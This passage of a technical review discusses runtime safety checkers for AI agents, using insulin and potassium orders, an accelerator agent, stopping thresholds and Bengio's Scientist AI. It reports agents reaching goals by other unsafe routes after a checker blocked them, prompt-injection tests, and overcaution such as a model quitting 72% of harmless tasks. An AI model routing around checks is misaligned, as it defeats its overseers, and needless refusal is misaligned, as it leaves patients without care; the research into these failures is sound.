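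### Simplex and the condition for switching

Some systems need continuous control, so something else has to take over when the checker blocks a bad command. Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, proposed relying on simplicity to make software robust, and questioned the common belief that diversity does so. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, from the University of Illinois, describes the resulting design, known as Simplex. It pairs a higher-performing but less reliable complex controller with a simple, highly reliable one, and a switch checks for safety and falls back to the simple one. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, argued that the idea has much wider uses.

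The switch has to act while the simple controller can still rescue the system. Call a state recoverable if the simple controller, taking over in that state, can keep the system safe from then on. The condition is:

The complex controller may carry out a command only if every state that could result before the next check is recoverable.

As with the fallback paths in Pek and Althoff's car, a system that starts in a recoverable state then stays in one.

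Suppose a language model proposes insulin doses, and the simple controller gives only the small background supply, which keeps glucose steady if no other insulin is active. The patient's glucose is 150, with 0.5 units still active, and each unit lowers glucose by at most 80. To stay at or above 70 after a new dose *d*, the patient needs:

150 − 80 × (0.5 + *d*) ≥ 70

So the model may give up to 0.5 units of insulin. If it proposes 1 unit, glucose could fall to 30, so the switch must block the dose. A switch that waited for the sensor to read 70 would act too late, because the simple controller can't remove insulin from the body.

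Besides the formula, the guarantee depends on the switch having an accurate reading of the current state and a correct limit on what can happen before the next check. The simple controller must also be ready to take over, and a fault in the complex controller must not be able to disable the simple one or the switch. Switching controllers doesn't help if both use the same faulty glucose sensor.

### Runtime assurance for language model agents

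Runtime assurance is the general name for enforcing safety while a system operates. Bensalem and colleagues argue that a language model agent needs at least three layers of it, because the relevant facts become available at different times. Their example is a robot in a care home that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 and bring water if needed:

1. Before looking at the building, the first layer compares the plan with the instructions and the home's rules. It rejects a plan to enter during rest hours.
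2. Before the robot moves, the second layer checks current conditions. Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure, so it blocks that visit.
3. During the visit, the third layer controls movement. When a resident steps into the corridor, the robot stops.

If the three layers work with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the probability that all three work is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2. With 99% for each, that is 97%. This bound holds even if all the layers use the same language model. Each layer guards against a different danger, so the robot needs all three to work. It is therefore safest when their failures coincide, in which case it would be safe 99% of the time. For two checkers that guard against the same danger, coinciding failures are the worst case.

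Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds the probability of each pair of layers failing together. That bound is wrong when all three layers can fail together. In the example, it adds 1% to 97% for each of the three pairs and gives 100%, although the true figure is 99%. The correct formula also subtracts the probability that all three fail at once. The paper's version is unsuitable for certifying an agent that uses one model throughout, because it can overstate that agent's safety.

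The paper argues for a design but does not test it. The design also poses a practical difficulty for hospitals, which would have to estimate the probabilities again whenever they replaced the language model.

### A particle accelerator that waits for approval

Agents with several layers of protection already work on particle accelerators. The Advanced Light Source at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. A wrong magnet setting can damage equipment or interrupt the beam, and every experiment usually loses at least 30 minutes when the beam is interrupted.

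Its agent runs on the software framework described in Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc's *Osprey* (2025). Osprey writes a complete plan, including what each step needs from earlier ones, so that people can review it before the agent operates any hardware. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a user asked the agent, in English, to find the range over which certain adjustable magnets had moved in the past three days. The agent then had to move each magnet through that range and back while measuring the beam's size at 30 points.

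The agent found the right control channels, retrieved the old positions and wrote a program to run the scan. Another program analysed the code without running it, and an operator had to approve every step that would change the machine. The measurements took about an hour. Preparing them took a few minutes, compared with several hours for an expert writing the program by hand.

Hellert (2026), in *Safety Architectures for Agentic AI in High-Stakes Accelerator Control*, divides the protection into four layers:

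- The language model writes only text, in an isolated environment, and has no direct access to the controls.
- People approve the plan, the code and the commands that change settings.
- A program checks every such command against a list of permitted channels and limits on its value and on how often commands may come.
- The scripts run in restricted environments, behind gateways that separate them from other networks.

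The third layer is the closest to a safety bag. Hellert calls the four layers independent, but they can still fail from the same cause. If the archive contained a wrong magnet position, the plan and the script would both use it, and an operator reading them might see nothing odd. Fixed limits that don't come from the archive could still stop an extreme command, but not a wrong one within the permitted range. Hellert and Bertwistle's team doesn't report how many bad commands the safeguards stopped, so the experiment mainly shows that useful work is possible with them in place.

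Other laboratories are adopting Osprey. Reichel, in an article for the Advanced Light Source, reports that the goal is to install it in control rooms at seven American national laboratories. Du and colleagues at Argonne, one of the seven, use it mostly to read data and confine changes to well-defined measurements. They tell developers to build physical safety limits into the tools an agent uses rather than rely on the agent to enforce them.

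Dividing the work can also leave actions unchecked. One of Argonne's tools for controlling instruments carries out commands as soon as it receives them, because its designers left human approval to the agent's software. If somebody connects the tool to an agent without an approval step, the equipment will move without review. A hospital could make the same mistake if its record system and its agent each relied on the other to ask the doctor for approval.

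### The case against full separation

A separate, simple checker lacks much of the planner's information, so it may stop more safe actions. Suppose a patient arrives from another hospital with a letter reporting a normal creatinine result from that morning. The planner reads the letter and orders potassium. The checker searches only its own hospital's laboratory results, finds no creatinine and blocks the order, as it would for every transferred patient. The BMW's checker similarly lacked the right-of-way rules that the human driver knew.

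Littlewood and Rushby acknowledge that when either of two systems can shut down a reactor, a failure to shut down becomes less likely, but unnecessary shutdowns may become more common.

Giving the checker the evidence but not the planner's conclusions partly solves this. Ghafouri's judges flagged far fewer correct runs once they could see the record's responses, and also seeing the agent's reasoning hardly helped. So the planner could tell the checker where to find the letter, and the checker could read the creatinine value itself. However, this makes the checker more complicated, and its simplicity was the main reason to trust it.

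Safety engineers usually avoid this dilemma by using several layers of protection, so that no single layer has to both be simple and use detailed information. A chemical plant may have a control system, an alarm for the operators, an automatic shutdown and a relief valve. The valve responds only to pressure, but it seldom opens unnecessarily because its threshold is far above normal operating pressure.

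The outermost layer could block any single potassium order above 100 mEq, which would stop the 300 mEq order and very few correct ones. More detailed rules could check the patient's identity, the dates and kidney function. A language model could read the letters and notes, and a doctor could decide cases where the layers disagree.

Adding layers can stop more safe orders. If three layers wrongly stop 1%, 2% and 3% of safe orders, together they stop between 3% and 6%. Adding layers also does little to prevent misses that share a cause. Three layers that each miss 10% of dangerous orders would together miss 0.1% if their errors were independent. But if 5% of dangerous orders depend on a false value that every layer accepts, at least 5% will get through no matter how many layers there are. A second source for that value would then help more than a fourth layer.

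Few hospitals could afford to separate everything. For a drug order, the most important separations probably come first in this table:

| What to keep separate | Why | What sharing costs |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the final command | The checker must be able to stop every order | The planner can bypass the check |
| Source of critical values | A second source can reveal a wrong or outdated value | One misdated blood result misleads both |
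| Reading of the record | The checker can notice what the planner misread | The checker repeats errors in the planner's summary |
| Specification and author | Another team may notice a missing hazard | Both programs lack the same kidney rule |
| Language model | A different model, or a set of rules, may catch what the planner overlooks | Both are more likely to miss the same danger, though a second copy still catches some |
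| Hardware and access rights | The checker must keep working when the planner fails | One crash or intrusion disables both |

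## Setting the point at which an action is stopped

Many checkers estimate the probability that an action will cause harm, and someone has to set the threshold above which the checker stops the action. If the threshold is too low, the checker stops almost every action, and if it is too high, dangerous actions get through.

### Weighing harm against delay

The simplest rule compares two costs. H is the cost of the harm if a dangerous action goes ahead, and C is the cost of stopping a safe one. If p is the probability that the action is harmful, letting it through costs p × H on average. Stopping it costs (1 − p) × C, because stopping is a mistake only if the action was safe. So stopping is cheaper when:

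p × H > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the rule:

stop when p > C / (C + H)

Suppose a hospital rates the harm from a bad potassium order at 100 and the harm from stopping a good one, which takes up a few minutes of a doctor's time, at 1. The threshold for stopping an order is then a 1 in 101 chance that it is bad, or just under 1%. At that threshold, 100 of every 101 stops are unnecessary, but they are still worth making because the one bad order they prevent would do as much harm as the 100 interruptions combined.

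Now suppose the patient's potassium is 2.5 and no doctor can look at the order for hours. The delay could disturb the patient's heart, so C might be 25. The threshold rises to 25/125, or 20%. An order with a 5% chance of harm should go ahead in this case, although it should be stopped in the first.

The formula assumes that stopping a dangerous order does no harm, but stopping it leaves this patient untreated whether or not the order was safe. If the delay causes harm C either way, the agent should stop when p > C/H, which is 25% here. The correction hardly matters when C is small compared with H.

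### Why most warnings are wrong when errors are rare

Suppose a checker catches 85% of faulty orders and raises a false alarm on 3% of correct ones. The table shows what happens over 10,000 orders.

| Share of orders that are faulty | Faulty orders caught | Correct orders stopped | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 or 9 of 10 | 300 | 3% |
| 1 in 100 | 85 of 100 | 297 | 22% |
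| 5 in 100 | 425 of 500 | 285 | 60% |

The checker is equally good in every row, but most of its warnings in the first two are wrong because there are so many more correct orders that can trigger false alarms.

The 85% and 3% come from Gemma 3 27B, one of the two best judges in Ghafouri's tests with planted errors. Ghafouri calculates that 25% of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct if 1% of runs were faulty, and 63% if 5% were. These results differ slightly from the table, probably because of rounding. If the judge flagged 5 of the 193 correct runs, its false alarm rate was 2.6%, which gives exactly Ghafouri's results.

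Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct warnings much more than catching extra errors does. If one order in a hundred is faulty, catching every error would raise that share from 22% to only 25%. Cutting false alarms from 3% to 1% instead would raise it to 46%.

With a 1% threshold, the stopping rule easily justifies acting on a warning that is correct 22% of the time. But the doctor who handles such warnings sees seven false alarms for every two real errors, and may stop reading the warnings carefully.

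### What false alarms do to people

Hospitals have long experienced this with software that warns about drug interactions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a 2025 review, cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts, with a median of 87%. If staff overrode 87% of the warnings in the example above, correct and incorrect alike, they would act on only 11 of the 85 errors the checker caught.

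Clinicians choose better than that, and many overrides are correct. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a 2013 study of primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, looked at the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. Of 496 overrides, 68% were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) points out that people may override an alert because it is a duplicate or they already know about an exception. It advises managers to track the reasons for overrides and what happens to patients afterwards, as well as the override rate.

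Overriding alerts can become a dangerous habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians who see too many false alerts may overlook a true one. In a British study cited by *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on self-reports from a single period, so it can't establish that the alerts were the cause.

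Showing fewer alerts seems to help. The 2025 review describes an academic medical centre whose new system averaged 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and made clinicians more willing to accept them. Even if the redesign kept every significant alert, about two-thirds of the remaining 12 per admission would still have been insignificant.

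Hospitals can also vary how forcefully an alert interrupts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports results from a hospital with three levels:

| Level of alert | Number of alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

The levels covered different kinds of mistakes, so forcefulness may not explain the whole difference. But reminders clearly do very little, so any hazard that could kill a patient belongs at a higher level. The study recommends mandatory alerts for drugs a patient must not have, warnings for unsuitable doses, and reminders for low-risk problems.

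Other remedies have been feasible in individual hospitals, including making clinicians justify overriding a serious alert and using machine learning to hide alerts that a prescriber usually ignores. Hiding alerts this way seems risky because almost a third of the sampled overrides in the Harvard study were inappropriate, and a program that learned from them would hide alerts that clinicians needed.

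*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of studies published up to the end of 2024, describes the alerts' benefit to patients as unproven.

Designers can include alert fatigue in the stopping rule by raising C, the harm assigned to a false alarm. If the doctor's lost time counts as 1 and the lost attention to later warnings counts as 3, C rises from 1 to 4 and the stopping threshold rises from 1% to almost 4%.

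### When the probability is uncertain

The rule needs a value for p, but the checker may have several plausible explanations of the evidence, each with a different probability of harm. Suppose a patient has no creatinine result, and the checker estimates a 99% chance that the kidneys are healthy and a 1% chance that they are failing. The potassium order has a 0.1% chance of causing harm if the kidneys are healthy and a 30% chance if they are failing. The weighted average is 0.4%, below the 1% threshold, so the order goes ahead.

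If those weights are right, using the average leads to the smallest losses in the long run. But the 1% may be little more than a guess, so a cautious checker could act on the 30% instead.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out when such caution gives a guarantee. They compare the checker to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Acting on the most pessimistic member's estimate of the risk is safe, because the correct member's estimate can't be higher. But some members' theories fit the evidence badly, so the checker should use only estimates from members whose theories remain plausible.

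The checker starts with a weight for each theory and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so theories that predicted the data well gain weight. It then ranks the theories by weight and keeps a theory on a shortlist if:

its weight ≥ α × (its weight + the weight of every theory ranked above it)

The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1. In the kidney example, an α of 0.005 keeps both theories, while an α of 0.05 drops failing kidneys. The bound is:

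true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory on the shortlist

This holds for every action at every moment, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is smaller than δ × w, where w is the true theory's starting weight.

The proof depends on the true theory rarely losing much weight. Misleading data can lower its weight for a while, but the probability that it ever falls below δ × w is at most δ. If it never falls that low, it stays above α. Because the weights add up to 1, this keeps the true theory on the shortlist, so the highest estimate on the list is at least as high as the true theory's.

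The guarantee has demanding assumptions. The true theory must be among those the checker considers, the checker must calculate the weights correctly, and each theory must give a probability for a defined harm. A set of theories that all ignore kidneys therefore offers no protection. The guarantee doesn't require observations to be independent of one another, unlike a simpler version of the bound, which also holds only after an unspecified amount of data.

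Caution can also block useful orders. If there are 1,000 theories with equal starting weights and the designer wants 95% assurance, α must be below 0.05 × 0.001, or 1 in 20,000. A theory with almost no support could then be enough to block an order.

### An experiment with exploding machines

Bengio, Cohen and their team tested the bound in a simple game. On each turn, an agent chooses among ten actions, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule determines which features earn rewards, and each reward includes random noise. The agent learns the rule as it plays. The game lasts up to 25 turns, but a reward above a set limit causes an explosion that ends it, so the actions with the highest rewards are also the most dangerous.

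The team compared several checkers over 10,000 games, varying the probability of an explosion at which each one blocked an action:

- **A checker that knew the hidden rule** had almost no explosions when the threshold was low, but many when it was 10%. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93% chance of an explosion (1 − 0.9²⁵).
- **A checker that used the weighted average** had no explosions at low thresholds and frequent ones at higher thresholds.
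- **The shortlist with a very small α** blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom exploded and earned little.
- **The shortlist with α close to 1** blocked few actions, and the agent often exploded.

With a moderate α, the shortlist performed sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than the average, so the experiment gives no clear reason to replace the average with a shortlist. It does illustrate the trade-off, because the settings with a strong guarantee allowed the agent to do little.

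The team lists overcaution among the open problems and suggests that a mentor could show the agent which actions are harmless. Researchers also don't know how to do the calculations efficiently for realistic theories, or how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, a system that could give honest estimates of the probability of harm. It would predict what happens without having goals of its own. A safety checker that had goals might skew its estimates to achieve them.

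*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a safety case that includes two features of training meant to keep the predictor from acquiring goals. First, the training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor would therefore treat a letter stating that a patient's kidneys are fine as evidence to weigh against other evidence about the kidneys. Second, training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world.

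A separate program uses the predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if the difference is too large. It measures the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), so a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% counts about as much as a rise from 0.1% to 1%, although the second adds ten times as much expected harm. The threshold therefore isn't equivalent to C / (C + H), and a designer who wanted to minimise expected loss would have to convert the threshold for each case.

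The main result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ E × R

If untrained predictors are sorted into groups with similar scores on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. E is the most that training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a million and E were 100, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in 10,000. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, for a mental-health chatbot to gradually harm many users, the predictor would have to misjudge a long series of its messages in the same direction. But nobody can calculate E or R directly, and the theorem assumes that E is limited.

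LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges that the safety case leaves out one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and larger agents built on top of the predictor, so the result doesn't cover an isolated bad drug order. The paper also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and notes that a different threshold is needed where withholding carries a risk, as it does for the patient with a potassium of 2.5.

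In September 2026, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to the project (LawZero, 2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a checker for other companies' AI systems. The safety case is theoretical. It specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but does not provide a finished algorithm for that step.

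### Who decides what harm costs?

The threshold depends heavily on H. If a hospital values the harm at 100 and a patient values it at 1,000, the hospital's threshold is 1% and the patient's is 0.1%. A hospital that carefully counts its staff's time but undervalues the patient's suffering will let more dangerous orders through.

Every threshold implicitly puts a number on an injury, though some people object to doing so. Stopping orders that have more than a 5% chance of causing harm implies that a harm is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, whether or not the designers discussed it. Only this ratio matters, so a hospital can ask doctors and patients how many unnecessary stops they would accept to prevent one injury. If the hospital writes down the answer, others can at least challenge it.

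Somebody also has to define the harm. In the 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues call this a very difficult question and leave it to people. They argue that the definition doesn't need to be perfect, because the predictor isn't trained to pursue it, and that the predictor can evaluate several interpretations of an ambiguous definition. Evaluating several interpretations helps with vague wording but not with a harm that nobody included, such as the danger of leaving a patient untreated.

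### Probabilities that can't be taken at face value

A threshold is useful only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, about 1% of the orders given a 1% chance of being dangerous are dangerous. Ghafouri asked the judges for the probability that a run was unsafe, but many gave a high number alongside a verdict of "safe", apparently reporting their confidence in the verdict instead. A program that treated those numbers as the probability of being unsafe would have stopped the runs that the judges were most confident were safe.

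After Ghafouri corrected for this, the average gap between the judges' confidence and their accuracy ranged from 3 to 19 percentage points. For Gemma 3 27B it was 9 points, which is far too large for a threshold of 1%.

A judge with no gap in such a test could still mislead a hospital, because about two-thirds of the runs in the test were faulty. Suppose the judge gives an order a 50% chance of being faulty, which is correct at the test's fault rate. The evidence has halved the odds of a fault, from 2 to 1 down to 1 to 1. In a hospital where one order in a hundred is faulty, the same evidence lowers the odds from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 198, so the correct probability is about 0.5%.

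A hospital can recalibrate a judge on its own records by grouping past orders by rating and counting how many in each group were dangerous. This takes a lot of data when harm is rare, since 1,000 orders correctly rated at 1% would include only about ten dangerous ones. The safety case for Scientist AI suggests allowing a margin for error, which works when the error is much smaller than the threshold. With a threshold of 1% and a possible error of 9 points, the checker would have to stop everything.

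### Small risks over many actions

Suppose an agent places 1,000 orders, each with a 0.1% chance of causing harm. Every order passes the 1% threshold. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

On average, one patient is harmed. If every order carried a 1% risk, the average would be ten, and at least one patient would almost certainly be harmed.

This doesn't necessarily mean the threshold is wrong. With H at 100 and C at 1, the expected total loss is 100 if all 1,000 orders go through and 999 if they are all stopped. The rule already accounts for each small risk, and patients as a group are better off if the orders go ahead.

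The rule fails when the actions affect one another, as repeated doses of potassium or insulin do, unless the checker estimates each dose's risk given the earlier ones. The rule also ignores whether harms happen together. If the 0.1% is the chance that the checker's model is wrong about every patient, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 patients are harmed, and otherwise none are. The average is still one harmed patient, but most hospitals would consider this much worse than occasional separate accidents.

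Bengio, Richardson and their team therefore set two limits, one for each answer and one for the whole period of use. They acknowledge that the risks of many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total. They suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to later work.

If a hospital allows a total risk of 1% over 1,000 actions, equal shares would be 0.001% each. That is about a thousand times stricter than the original threshold, and hardly any potassium order would pass. Unequal shares are more practical. If 990 of the actions are lookups with a risk of one in a million each, their combined risk is about 0.1%, which leaves 0.9% for the ten drug orders, or 0.09% each. The total stays within 1% even if the risks are related, because the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances.

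A shared budget could run out by early afternoon, and the agent would then refuse orders for patients simply because they arrived late. Giving each patient a separate budget avoids this, and it suits drugs whose doses accumulate in the body. But the hospital's total risk then grows with every patient it admits.

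## Deciding what happens when an action is stopped

When a checker stops an action, the patient still needs whatever the action was meant to achieve. The agent has to do something next, and that can also cause harm.

### Six responses to an outdated result

Suppose it is Friday, the patient's last potassium result is 3.2 from Monday, and the checker stops an order for 30 mEq because the result is too old. Weld and Etzioni's four responses apply while the planner is still building a plan, but here the agent already has one. It could respond in six ways:

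1. **Repair the action.** No edit to the order can make Monday's result recent, but the agent can repair the plan by requesting a blood test first. If the new level is 3.3, the formula gives 20 mEq, and the new order goes through the whole check. If it is 3.6, the patient needs no potassium.
2. **Substitute a safer action.** A dose of 10 mEq would do less damage if the level has risen since Monday, but it still relies on the old result, so the checker would stop it too. Substitution works better when the drug itself is the problem, as with the cancer patient who needed an antibiotic other than gentamicin.
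3. **Take the fallback action.** The hospital could decide in advance that the agent holds the potassium, asks a nurse to connect a heart monitor, requests an urgent blood test, and pages a doctor if there is no result within an hour.
4. **Ask a human.** A doctor may have seen a newer result from another hospital, or may decide that the patient's symptoms justify treatment before the result arrives.
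5. **Refuse.** The agent declines the order, gives the reason, and carries on with its other work for the patient. This is right if somebody tells it to use Monday's result anyway and has no authority to waive the test.
6. **Abandon the task.** If the laboratory system is down and the agent can't read any results, it should hand the whole task to a person, with a list of what it has and hasn't done. If it has already stopped a potassium drip to switch the patient to tablets, that belongs at the top of the list.

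### Which response should come first

Repairing the stopped action is usually the best first choice, because the patient gets treatment soon and nobody has to be interrupted. But the order of preference depends on what is wrong and how long the patient can wait.

| What the checker finds | First response | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A dose of 300 mEq instead of 30 | Repair the dose and check again | Ask a doctor |
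| An outdated result, and the patient can wait | Repair the plan by adding a blood test | Take the fallback action |
| An outdated result, and the patient's heartbeat is irregular | Ask a doctor at once, and start the fallback action | Call the emergency team |
| A drug that is unsafe for this patient | Substitute another drug | Ask a doctor |
| The wrong patient's record | Refuse the order | Ask which patient the doctor meant |
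| A glucose sensor that has stopped working | Take the fallback action | Ask the patient for a finger-prick reading |

A stopped train or car is usually safe, but medicine often has no safe stopping point. People with type 1 diabetes need some insulin even when they aren't eating. Without it, acids build up in the blood, which can become life-threatening within hours of a pump stopping. The fallback in Sarkar's insulin controller therefore keeps a small background supply of insulin running. But even that is dangerous if the patient's glucose is already low and falling.

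The danger of withholding potassium depends on how long the patient has to wait. Suppose the order has a 2% chance of seriously harming the patient when the agent has only Monday's result to go on. If waiting an hour for a blood test carries a 0.1% chance of equally serious harm, the agent should test first. If the laboratory is closed until morning and waiting that long carries a 3% chance, holding the order is more dangerous than carrying it out, and the agent should call a doctor immediately. Every stop therefore needs a deadline, after which somebody reconsiders it.

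### How well repair works

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a checker for retail, airline and telephone-company agents, with rules written in Lean. They also wrote a program that looks for a small change to a blocked action that keeps the user's intention and provably satisfies the rules. They ran it on 1,613 actions that had already been blocked. Only 252 had been blocked because of a wrong value, which an edit might fix. The program found a proven repair for 88 of those 252, typically in two milliseconds. Most of the repairs sent a refund to the original payment method.

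This kind of repair could work for about 5% of the blocked actions. It did not work for the other 164 actions with a wrong value. The remaining 1,361 needed another step first, the customer's approval, a different tool, or no action at all. An outdated blood result also calls for another step first.

A repair can also satisfy the rules and still be wrong. If the only limit is 100 mEq per order, a program that lowers a 300 mEq dose just enough to comply will stop at 100, even if the patient needs only 30. The program should instead recompute the dose from the patient's level.

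The agent can also fix the plan itself if the checker explains the problem. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a checker to answer "proceed", "update" or "refuse", and to include advice on revising the plan with each "update". They tested it mainly on ordinary tasks in which an attacker had inserted a malicious instruction. Across four agents, adding the checker raised average task success from 28% to 69% and reduced the attacks' success rate from 74% to 10%.

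A comparison with another checker in the same system suggests how much the advice matters. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and the malicious instruction hidden in a tool's response, both checkers held successful attacks to 6% or less. But the agent completed 81% of the tasks with the "update" checker, while with the other checker it refused 87% and completed only 13%.

The benefit was much smaller in *RAIL Guard*, where Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own system on four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Blocking unsafe tool calls reduced the share of runs with such calls from 10.6% to 7.7%. Letting the agent revise its plan lowered this to 7.1%, but the further drop could easily be chance. Blocking did not reduce the number of tasks completed.

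### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) reported much worse results. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The agents had to follow rules such as confirming the customer's identity and getting explicit consent before an irreversible change. One version of each agent had no checker, another had a checker with general guidance, and a third had a checker with the written policy. The same model served as both planner and checker. Each version ran every task three times, for 2,970 runs in total.

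The checker blocked up to 94% of non-compliant actions, but the safe success rate was below 5% in most settings and never exceeded 5.3%. Agents often reached the goal by another unsafe route. Their recovery rate after a block ranged from about 21% in simpler tasks to almost zero in complex retail ones.

Despite the name "verifier tax", the data don't show that checking reduces safe success. Without a checker, the safe success rate was between 0% and 2.6%, and it was no higher than with a checker in any setting. The agents were poor at these tasks, completing at most 29% of them even counting unsafe successes. Among runs with a checker and no technical errors, those with a rejected action succeeded 18.7% of the time, not much less than the 21.3% for those without one. Checking clearly increased computation, with agents processing between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens.

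Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as Very Low because it comes from a single study that covered one kind of task and reported no confidence intervals. They suggest that models recover badly because their training included few refusals, but nobody has tested this.

Later results with stronger models are more encouraging. Sankar and colleagues tested five newer Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, on a later version of the same benchmark. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the checker, 68.9% when it only told them an action had been blocked, and 70.9% when it also gave the reason and a hint. The 1.8-point drop with reasons and hints could be due to chance, and no forbidden action went through. The GPT-5 agent that Hong and colleagues tested on hospital records completed at least as many tasks with guardrails as without.

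Recovery was still rare. The agents later met the missing requirement and carried out the action for 5.5% of blocked actions when they were given no reason for the block, and for 9.1% when they were given one. Even a perfect agent would score well below 100%, because some of the blocked actions should never have gone ahead, such as refunds the customer wasn't entitled to.

### Telling agents that they may quit

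An agent can also decide on its own to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (October 2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios where the user's request was harmless but left out something important. A language model simulated the tools, which included bank accounts, smart locks and hospital records.

Each agent worked under three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting. The second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if every available action might do harm or if it lacked the information to act safely. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Under the second set of instructions, the agent noticed the ambiguity but still sent the money to the first address, while under the third it stopped and asked.

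On scales from 0 to 3, the third set raised safety by 0.39 on average and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The results varied widely by model. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23, but it quit 72% of the tasks. GPT-5's score rose from 1.80 to 2.13, and it quit 12%. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever quit and became no safer.

The loss of helpfulness was small partly because of the scoring. An agent that correctly quit to ask for clarification earned 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, about twice the average score of agents with no instruction to quit. It also earned the top safety score, and the rubric didn't penalize harm caused by inaction. The study is therefore good evidence that clear instructions make many models stop more often, but it doesn't show that stopping is right when inaction could cause harm, as with a patient who needs insulin.

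### Sorting actions into execute, ask and refuse

In *SAFETY SENTRY* (July 2026), Chen, Hu and Wang describe a small model that decides whether an agent should execute an action, ask a person, or refuse. They trained it on 7,767 labelled actions, some from working office software and a hospital-record system with invented patients, and others from public benchmarks. The "ask" label covers missing details, unclear authority, ambiguous targets, irreversible actions with large effects, and facts that nobody has recently verified. An order based on Monday's potassium result would fall into the last group, although a good agent would request a new test before asking a doctor.

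The model gives each label a probability and refuses if "refuse" is the most likely. Otherwise it executes the action when:

P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask)) ≥ τ

Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 for execute, 0.30 for ask and 0.10 for refuse. The ratio of execute to execute plus ask is 0.67, which is below a threshold τ of 0.68, so the model asks. Designers can raise τ for riskier work without retraining the model. The τ that best balanced the two kinds of error was 0.78 for a password store and 0.38 for a system that tracks support requests.

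| Model and test | Asked when it should have executed | Executed when it should have asked | Harmful actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Sentry, familiar services | 5.05% | 4.96% | 92.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, same test | 13.52% | 14.75% | 82.11% |
| Safety Sentry, an email service absent from training | 16.49% | 7.69% | 93.55% |

The comparison gives Safety Sentry an advantage, because Claude had not trained on these labels. People agreed with 92% of the test labels, so some of the answers counted as errors are matters of opinion. The last row is probably the best guide for a hospital with its own software, and in that row the model asked three times as many needless questions.

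Safety Sentry can also use a user's saved preferences, such as standing permission for routine changes. When Chen and colleagues made these preferences contradictory or outdated, the model skipped 12% of necessary questions, up from 5.7%. An old permission, such as one a doctor gave last month, can therefore mislead the agent.

### What the reviewer needs to see

Asking a person helps only if they can judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what it would do. A doctor who sees only the POST request for a potassium order has the same problem.

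For the stopped order, the doctor should see:

- the patient's name and the proposed dose
- Monday's result with its date, and any potassium given since
- the latest creatinine result
- the reason for the stop
- how long a new test would take, and the risk of waiting for it

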